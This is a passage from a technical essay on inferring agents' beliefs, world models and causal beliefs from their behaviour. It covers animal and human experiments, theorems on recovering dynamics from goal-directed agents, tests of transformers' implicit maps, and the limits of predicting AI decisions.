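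They tested this on a "catching fireflies" task in virtual reality. A target blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent can only estimate its position from how the ground seems to flow past. The method accurately recovered a simulated agent's parameters from its attempts at 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded moments each. Like the two-box test, this shows that the method works on agents that do plan in the way it assumes.

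*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied inverse rational control to real monkeys. The fitted model showed that the monkeys changed how much weight they gave to vision when the controls behaved unexpectedly. It also implied that they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. It's hard to be sure that this reflects value, because a monkey that expected to miss more often after a turn would also have reason to neglect targets to the side.

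*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people on the same task. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. According to the fitted models, they underestimated how fast they were turning and were less reluctant to move the joystick. Underestimating their turning speed would make them turn for too long, which would explain the curves.

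The differences between the groups in any single parameter were small compared with the uncertainty about it. Chen and colleagues got a clearer separation by finding the combination of all the parameters that best distinguished the groups. The participants' beliefs about how strongly the joystick turned them contributed most to this combination. But with 39 people and at least eight parameters, some combination would separate the groups fairly well by chance, so the finding needs a test on new participants.

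*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, another steering study, provides simpler evidence of a false internal dynamics model. The joystick varied at random across trials between controlling people's speed and controlling their acceleration. People didn't fully adapt to the changes, whether they could see their motion, feel it or both. The researchers could explain the errors well by assuming that people misjudged how the joystick currently worked.

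### Poor eyesight or an unpredictable world

Some parameters are especially hard to separate because they have the same effect on the belief update. Suppose a person follows a dot that makes random jumps, and q is the variance they expect the jumps to have. They also see the dot imprecisely, and r is the variance of the error they expect in each sighting. With a Kalman filter, the person ends up moving their estimate a fixed fraction K of the way towards each new sighting, where

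K² / (1 − K) = q / r

K is one half when q = 1 and r = 2, and also when q = 2 and r = 4. A person with the second pair of values expects a jumpier dot and trusts their eyes less, but points to the same places as a person with the first. Only their uncertainty differs, with a variance of 2 instead of 1. To separate the two cases, the observer needs a task in which uncertainty affects what people do, such as one where they can pay for another look.

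An experimenter can instead change the quality of the evidence and leave the dynamics unchanged. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* did this with macaques in the firefly task by making the ground texture 50 times sparser. The monkeys then had to rely much more on what they had learned about how the joystick moves them, so their errors should reveal more about that internal model.

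*Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* describes an experiment in which people tracked a hidden state that sometimes reversed. In one of two conditions, they were slower to change their minds, as if they thought reversals were rarer. The researchers rejected the alternative explanation that people thought the evidence was less reliable, because people responded to the evidence itself equally strongly in both conditions and had been told that it came from the same distributions.

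The effort of acting also makes an agent's beliefs harder to infer. Someone who follows a moving dot sluggishly may see it poorly, expect it to turn back or want to save effort. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* presents a method that estimates all of these together from tracking movements, along with the variability of the movements. In data from earlier experiments, the method estimated both how well people could see the target and how they believed it moved. An analysis that considered only eyesight would have attributed the whole delay to poor vision.

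### Looking for the belief in the brain

Inverse rational control estimates what the animal believes at each moment, and researchers can compare these estimates with brain activity. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) describes how to test whether neural activity represents the inferred beliefs, changes as those beliefs should, and leads to the actions they should produce. It demonstrates these tests on simulated behaviour and neurons, where the answer was known.

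Recordings from real monkeys make the approach look promising. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (2023), single neurons encoded the monkey's distance from the hidden target in a task like the firefly one. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, monkeys moved freely and chose when and where to look for food. A compressed summary of their prefrontal activity predicted their choices better than the true state of the task did, as expected if the monkeys were acting on beliefs that sometimes differed from the truth. This result doesn't show that those beliefs follow the update rule above, since a summary of brain activity could also reflect habits or motivation.

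### Forgetting, and paying to look

So far, the agent has remembered everything it saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, consider agents that forget. In their simulated maze, an agent can look at an object in a room at the bottom, then must walk to whichever of two places at the top has a matching object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of disappearing.

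Each agent acts as well as its memory allows. An agent that never forgets looks once and goes straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4, the agent stays to look several times, and at θ = 0.7 it sometimes starts walking up and then goes back to check. An agent that forgets everything immediately doesn't look and picks a side at random.

The method considers several values of θ at once. For each, it simulates many ways the agent's memories could have decayed, and gives more weight to those that explain the next action. In an example with a true θ of 0.4, the early actions also fitted 0.6, but with more actions the method settled on 0.4. After 100 steps, the average error across all the tests was less than 0.01. This is impressive, although the true value was always one of the 11 candidates (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1).

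Zhu and colleagues also used the estimates to train an assistant. It rarely intervened when agents had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

Both the agent and the observer in these tests know the true dynamics. Without that assumption, an agent might go back to check either because it has forgotten the object or because it remembers the object but thinks someone may have swapped it. An observer might be able to tell these apart, because an agent that expects swaps should become gradually less sure on every trip, while a forgetful one should be sure on some trips and completely lost on others.

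Agents may also choose how much to see. Rawat and Rust describe models of "rational inattention", in which an agent incurs a penalty for gathering information about the state and decides how much to gather. Researchers can fit such models to choices to estimate the rewards and the penalty together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this for agents that decide when to stop gathering evidence, for example when searching for something or watching for a sudden change. If the agent may also have false beliefs, its choices are ambiguous in another way, because an agent that stops looking early may face a high penalty for looking or may wrongly think there is nothing left to learn.

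### How people attribute beliefs to each other

People make inferences like these all the time. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. An onlooker might think she has changed her mind or just finished an errand. Baker and colleagues proposed that people reach such conclusions by imagining how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, then using Bayes' rule to see which goal best explains the actions.

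They tested this with animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In three experiments, people judged a figure's current goal as it moved, judged its goal at an earlier point, or predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared these judgments with models in which goals could change or include intermediate stops, and with a simpler rule based on how the figure was moving. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and can adapt the kinds of goals they consider.

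In these models, the figure sees the whole maze, so it has no false beliefs. In later "Bayesian theory of mind" models, which Rawat and Rust also describe, the person being watched solves a POMDP and may be mistaken. The onlooker can then consider the possibility that the woman thought the shop was open until she was close enough to see the sign. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives equations for jointly inferring an agent's goal and its whole sequence of beliefs, using much the same logic as inverse rational control.

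Wu and colleagues try to infer what the animal believes, and can check their answer when the animal is simulated. Baker and colleagues instead study what people conclude when they watch someone, so they check their models against people's judgments. A model could match those judgments perfectly even if the judgments were wrong. The figures in the mazes had no goals apart from what the animators had in mind.

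Flexible models also match participants' judgments more easily if researchers can adjust them after seeing those judgments. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models people who can learn either by trying things themselves or by watching someone else, which uses fewer resources. The researchers fixed every parameter in advance and used the same values in all four experiments, so they couldn't tune the model to agree with the participants.

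Other recent systems use language models to apply these ideas to situations that nobody has described mathematically. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes which beliefs, goals and other variables to include, and revises the list as it goes. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) can use a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal and belief is to take each action. But language models learn about behaviour largely from what people write about each other, so their estimates may contain the mistakes people make about each other. One could test this by showing people and language models the simulated animal with the two boxes, and asking how often the animal thinks the food comes back.

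## Recovering dynamics by giving an agent many goals

The methods so far all need a theory of how the agent plans, such as the softmax rule, and an observer with the wrong theory will infer the wrong beliefs. An observer can assume less if the agent follows instructions. Many AI systems have a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a stated goal as input and acts to achieve it, so an observer can give one agent thousands of goals and see what it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal the true dynamics of its environment. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent plans or how it was trained.

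As with inverse soft Q-learning, one goal would not be enough, because the dynamics have far more unknowns than a single policy can determine. Each additional goal gives the observer another policy to learn from.

### Measuring how good the agent is

Richens and colleagues consider environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve each sub-goal now, at the next step or eventually. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

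The agent's failure rate, δ, is defined relative to the best possible policy. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. An optimal agent has δ = 0, while δ = 1 sets no minimum on the agent's chance of success.

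### Betting on a transition

Suppose an agent on the riverbank has a 30% chance of crossing at each attempt and can always get back to try again. The observer gives it the goal of raising a red or blue flag and then attempting the crossing ten times. The agent achieves the goal if it raises the red flag and succeeds at most k times, or if it raises the blue flag and succeeds more than k times. Because it has to raise a flag before its first attempt, the flag shows which bet it prefers.

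| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives the right probability, 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse bet as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2 and k = 3 the agent can therefore choose either flag, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

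The agent never has to enter the water, because the observer needs only its first action for each k. In the general algorithm, any two different actions can serve as the flags. The observer doesn't have to try every k either, since with 25 attempts, five questions are enough if each halves the remaining range. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so recovering all its dynamics would take about 10,000 questions.

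### How accurate the estimate is

Let P be the true probability of the transition, N the number of attempts in each bet, and k* the value at which the agent first raises the red flag, having chosen blue at k* − 1. These choices and the definition of δ imply that the chance of at most k* successes and the chance of at least k* successes are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This bound is 1/2 for a perfect agent, which makes k* the median number of successes, and 1/3 for an agent with δ = 0.5.

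A value with that much probability on both sides can't be far from the average. The number of successes has an average of NP and a variance of NP(1 − P), so the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives:

|k* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the right place and acting and one for the outcome, and raising the flag takes one more. N attempts therefore make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N and substituting for it gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

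|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, which allows 25 attempts, the estimate is within 0.10 of the truth if δ = 0 and within 0.14 if δ = 0.5. Four times as many attempts would halve these errors. The estimate would be within 0.10 even for an agent with δ = 0.9, if that failure rate held for goals of depth 501. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve long goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it often fails.

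### Rare events and immediate goals

The bound is much less useful for rare transitions. If P = 0.01, a perfect agent with n = 51 gives an estimate within 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An event with a 1% chance has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so the agent prefers "at most 0", exactly as it would if the event were impossible. It makes the same choice for every probability below about 2.7%. The agent may know about such events, but it doesn't need to know about them to pass the test. This is a serious gap if an observer is worried about rare events, such as a brake failure.

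Agents that are good only at immediate goals reveal even less. If the goal is to be on the far bank at the next step, a perfect agent will try to cross whether its chance of success is 1% or 99%, since staying put would certainly fail. Its choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the next step, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. The same choices would be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, and there the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Bets don't help, because raising a flag and then crossing takes two steps.

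### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. The agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, estimated the dynamics from what happened, and planned with their estimates. The observer saw only the agents' choices between bets on runs, such as 20 successes or 7 failures in a row. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these agents.

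| Maximum goal depth | Trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee, but the algorithm still worked. As agents became able to handle longer goals with a low average failure rate, the error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its condition.

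Goals deeper than 50 hardly improved the estimates, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 pairs of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, which was also the observer's final error. So the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model that the researchers built into the agent, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model will acquire one.

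### The true dynamics or the agent's own

The main theorem is about the true dynamics, but Richens and colleagues also give a variant about the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent's chance of success, calculated with its own internal dynamics model, is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance possible under that model. The same algorithm recovers the internal model with the same error bound. This assumption is weaker than the axioms of Savage's theorem because the agent may have false beliefs and may plan somewhat badly.

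Suppose the agent believes its chance of crossing the river is 80% when it is really 30%. With ten attempts, it switches flags at k = 8, so the observer's estimate is 0.8, which matches the agent's belief but not the true chance. The agent also fails the main theorem's test of competence, because at k = 7 it raises the blue flag, which would win only 0.2% of the time, when the red flag would win 99.8% of the time.

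The algorithm gives 0.8 whichever assumption the observer makes, so what the number measures depends on which assumption is true. The observer can check competence by making the agent play out its bets and counting the wins. Checking whether the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs is harder. But if the observer can measure the river separately, the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 is good evidence of a false belief, provided the agent wants to win its bets and can do the arithmetic.

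### What "contains a world model" means

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An agent could store a long list of which flag to raise for each bet, and the observer could calculate the river's dynamics from that list even if nothing in the agent could simulate a crossing.

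Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it is applied to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

The theorem requires more of a model than its best-known predecessor, the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, the earlier theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a policy without randomness. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but the "model" is just the policy, which may take the same action in every state. Nobody could work out how a system behaves from a policy that always takes the same action.

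Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first extends the result to agents that can act at random. An agent that chooses its flag by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, so its δ is at most 0.5, yet nothing can be inferred from its flags. Cifuentes proves that recovery is still possible for any δ below 0.5, though with a larger error bound.

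Cifuentes then shows that the result still holds if the agent can see only part of the environment, or nothing at all. A blind agent can do well on the bets because they have no time limit. After raising its flag, it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts at the crossing, though it may never find out whether it won. It only has to choose the right flag, which takes the probability of a successful crossing and some arithmetic. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and points out that a blind agent wouldn't need to know the environment if the goals were about what it observes.

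The bets are nearly direct questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that answers them well must have the probabilities. We learn less from the theorem about what an agent needs to know to cook a meal or cross a city. Richens and colleagues partly answer this worry by noting that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals and that many other sets would probably work. Cifuentes found one such set, in which the agent chooses between only two sequences at a time (a run of successes or a run of failures) and the error shrinks faster as goals get longer. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, deal with limited sight differently. They assume that an observer can restart the environment and lead the agent back to roughly the same situation, and show that an optimal agent must then encode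 a model that predicts what it will observe.

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a neural network. They typically train a small program, called a probe, to read information such as the position on a game board from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. Then they alter those activations and check that the network's moves change to match. This can find knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour, for instance when an agent understands the game but plans badly. However, it requires access to the network, researchers may have to retrain the probe whenever the network changes, and the probe may compute some of the information itself rather than read it from the network. The bets need only the agent's answers, so an outsider could use them on a company's private system. They also reveal what the agent expects each action to lead to, which probes usually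 don't because they read only the current state.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no bound below 1 on an imperfect agent's failure rate can hold as goals get longer without limit. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 10% less often than the best possible agent. If it must achieve that goal seven times in a row, returning to the start each time, its chance of success is at most 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent has no memory and does no better on later repetitions. The result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum goal depth. But it undermines the idea that one can learn the dynamics as precisely as one likes from an agent that often fails, since the agent's failure rate will rise as the goals get longer.

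Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They use goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition, and they offer narrower bets: exactly r successes in N attempts, or exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r when P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1). With a 30% chance of crossing and ten attempts, it prefers exactly 3 to exactly 2, and exactly 3 to exactly 4. This puts P between 3/11 and 4/11, and the midpoint, 0.32, is the estimate. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most:

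1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, a perfect agent now gives an estimate within 0.02 instead of 0.10. If δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.055 and the old one is 0.105. But the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts increases, so for this δ the old bound becomes tighter after about 240 attempts.

Before relying on the estimate, the observer has to certify the transition by checking that its true probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices, so the observer must already know the true probability, for example from a simulator or from records. An auditor can use the method to find which parts of a known environment an agent has understood, but not to discover unknown dynamics.

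In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates for certified transitions became more accurate as goals got longer, while those for the rest stayed poor. Certification itself creates some of this difference, because it excludes transitions where the agent's choices disagree with the truth. A test in a 625-state maze is more persuasive. When Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, an agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often went round in circles.

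Lu and colleagues also prove that outside knowledge is necessary. If an agent does badly at some set of goals in the real environment, there is a false environment in which the same behaviour would be good enough. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and works only from its behaviour may therefore recover this false environment. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about transitions that fail certification. The agent may have a false model of them, or it may have planned badly.

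### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a network that seemed to have learned Manhattan's street map. They used New York taxi journeys to create turn-by-turn directions, and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The networks were not given the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

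Three networks each learned from a different kind of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. Given a new start and destination, all three produced a valid route between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

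The usual test of such a network's world model checks whether its next step is legal, and the three networks passed almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can score almost perfectly on this test without any model of its environment. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players simply fill a board seven columns wide. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

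They therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations from there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 on this test, and even the one trained on random walks scored only 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random errors didn't explain this, because routes from the true map with the same error rate produced a much better drawing.

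The researchers used detours to show the practical effect. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
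| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

These results fit the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A given turn at a given intersection always leads to the same place, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the theorem's error bound is zero for any δ below 1. An agent that met the theorem's condition would therefore have a completely correct map. But the taxi networks were good at only one kind of goal, getting from one place to another without interruption. A perfect driver would have completed every journey even with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, but the first network completed only 8%, an average failure rate of 0.92.

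Varied training helped, as one would expect if an agent learns the dynamics because it has to handle a wide range of situations. Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. A network trained on artificially generated games did well on their tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Results from either kind of test call for caution, though, because the random-walk taxi network handled most detours well but still had an incoherent map.

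### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The way a network generalises from a few examples of a new task is also evidence of what it had already understood. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they trained it further on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that understood orbits in those terms should have given similar answers for similar situations. Instead, it often gave different answers for nearly identical situations and similar answers for very different ones.

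The researchers also trained the network to predict the force of gravity on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For each of five samples of solar systems, the search produced a different, nonsensical formula, such as one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

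The force test is somewhat unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that had learned Newton's laws from orbits alone would still have trouble distinguishing a heavy planet from a light one. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law had access to the masses. But the missing masses can't fully explain the network's failure, because three of the five formulas didn't include distance, which was available to the network.

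An experiment with Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only as much about the board as they need to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. An observer who tested only the legality of its moves would have wrongly concluded that it knew the board.

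Newer designs have not clearly solved the problem. The 2025 study included Mamba and Mamba-2, which keep a running summary of a sequence instead of looking back over all of it. They were better than the transformer at tracking a position on a line of five squares, but the LSTM, a design from 1997, did best. All of them did worse on Othello than on the line.

The 2024 study tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 of the same size at solving the puzzles and at treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent clues alike. Much more capable systems have since replaced all eight, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones. An observer could offer a current language model the river bets in words, but its answers might not match what it does when it has to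 cross. Like the driver who can recite the stopping distance on ice, it may have one model of its environment for answering questions and another for acting.

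## What behaviour shows about an agent's causal beliefs

An internal dynamics model describes what an agent expects to follow from its own actions. It doesn't determine what the agent would expect if something else changed, for example if a sensor broke or a new drug came into use. That depends on the agent's beliefs about what causes what, and two agents can disagree about causes even if they agree about everything that has happened so far.

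Suppose two farmers each own a barometer whose needle points to "low" when the air pressure is low. Pressure is low on half of all days. It rains on 70% of those days and 10% of the others. The first farmer knows that low pressure moves the needle and brings rain. The second believes that the needle brings the rain. When the needle points to "low", both think the chance of rain is 70%, and both cover their hay.

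One morning, before either farmer has looked, a child pushes both needles to "low" and then admits it. The first farmer has learned nothing about the pressure, so he или she puts the chance of rain at the average for all days, 40%, and leaves the hay uncovered. The second farmer still thinks the chance is 70% and covers it. An observer with years of records from before that morning could not have predicted which farmer would cover the hay.

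### Seeing a low needle and setting one

A structural causal model describes such beliefs precisely. It gives each variable a function that sets its value from its direct causes and from influences outside the model, and it assigns probabilities to those outside influences. The field goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. The farmers agree about the needle but not about the rain:

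- First farmer: needle = f(pressure), rain = g(pressure, chance)
- Second farmer: needle = f(pressure), rain = g(needle, chance)

An intervention, written do(needle = low), replaces the needle's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. For the first farmer, P(rain | needle = low) is 0.7 but P(rain | do(needle = low)) is 0.4, because pushing the needle breaks its link with the pressure. For the second farmer, both are 0.7. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), seeing smoke changes the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not.

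*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how an agent's preferences between interventions can reveal its causal model. For example, a farmer could be offered a choice between someone pushing a barometer's needle to "low" and someone doing that and also making it rain. If the farmer cares about rain but is indifferent between the two options, the farmer must think that pushing the needle would itself bring rain.

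If an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms, an observer can use them to recover a causal model, probabilities and a utility function. The causal model is unique only if the agent is never indifferent for reasons unrelated to its causal beliefs, as a farmer with no hay would be about rain. This method requires a lot of data because the observer needs the agent's ranking of every possible intervention, including making it rain. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) uses data that are easier to collect. The observer shows the agent different records of past events and infers its causal beliefs from how its choices change.

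### Two internal models that fit the same patients

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new situation. They assume that the AI has an internal structural causal model and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the observer can measure this utility.

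They also assume that the AI is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what follows from each of its possible decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. Grounding is a form of rational expectations, so the observer starts with the beliefs that methods for recovering false beliefs have to infer. Even so, the observer cannot always predict the AI's choices in a new situation.

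In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The result depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure, and a hidden trait that comes in five equally common types.

| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Low | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Low | Well | Ill |
| 4 | High | Well | Well |
| 5 | Low | Ill | Ill |

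The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and result occurs, not the types. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B.

Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. For the other three types, nobody has seen what either treatment does at high blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly but differ about these patients:

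- In the first model, A fails all three types and B works for types 3 and 5. Overall, A works for 20% of patients and B for 80%.
- In the second, A works for all three types and B for none of them. Overall, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

An AI with the first model would prescribe B, and one with the second would prescribe A.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

To rule out treatment A, the observer has to show that the AI would prefer B under every internal model that fits the data. It is enough to check the model least favourable to B, in which B fails everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes, and A works for all of them. If z is the value that the intervention sets, the observer can rule out A when:

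P_B(z, well) − [P_A(z, well) + 1 − P_A(z)] > 0

The first term is the share of patients who have blood pressure z and do well with B. The bracket contains the same share for A, plus the share whose blood pressure is not z. In the example this gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Swapping the treatments to test whether the observer can rule out B gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

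The AI may therefore think that B's success rate with the second drug is anywhere from 0.4 lower than A's to 0.8 higher. Bellot and colleagues prove that the test can't be improved without further assumptions, because whenever it fails, two internal models fit the data but rank the treatments differently. The full version also covers an AI that learns something about the patient before deciding.

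In this example, no treatment results could have settled the matter. Even if B had cured everyone with high blood pressure and A had cured none of them, the test would have given 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, because 60% of patients had low blood pressure. If instead 90% had already had high blood pressure, and B had worked for 80% of them and A for 20%, the result would have been 0.72 − (0.18 + 0.1) = 0.44, and the observer could have ruled out A. An observer can predict more when the intervention brings about something that was already common.

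### Assumptions that widen or narrow the limits

The table gives the limits in the medical example under other assumptions. A value of −1 means the data provide no information.

| Situation | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
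| As in the first row, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The patients are older and 90% have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure has changed in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. If the AI also ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a treatment only when its disadvantage exceeds some margin.

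Other assumptions narrow the limits. One is that the AI is grounded in several environments, including some where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables. Another is that the observer knows part of the causal structure, for example that a recorded variable accounts for any misleading association between blood pressure and recovery.

The limits allow for every internal model that fits the data, even implausible ones. For example, a doctor might find it hard to believe that raising blood pressure would make A work for everyone for whom it failed at low pressure and make B useless for those same people. Medical knowledge could narrow the limits considerably, but only if the observer has reason to think the AI has that knowledge too.

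### Beliefs about harm and fairness

On one common definition, a doctor who prescribes B harms a patient if the patient would have done better with A. The AI knows that A works for 40% of patients and that B fails for 40%, but the patients A would help and the patients B would fail could be the same people or entirely different people. These success rates are compatible with the AI believing that choosing B harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients, so its behaviour limits what it could believe about harm but doesn't determine it. In the table of types, B harms 20% of patients, all of type 3.

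An AI's behaviour reveals even less about the fairness of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if the AI expects the same result had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose 70% of people in one group do well under some decision. The AI might believe that none of them would have done well as members of the other group, or that all of them would. The success rate it expects for them in the other group, minus their actual rate, could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

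This range is always one unit wide and always includes zero, so no behaviour could show that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair. An observer could still compare the two groups' actual outcomes, but that would test a different definition of fairness.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

An observer can learn much more by watching the same agent in many altered versions of its environment. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's choices. The later many-goals theorem of Richens and colleagues keeps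 the environment fixed and varies the goal instead.

A thermostat has no internal model of its environment. As Levine points out, if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. A device that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would have to track what its output does.

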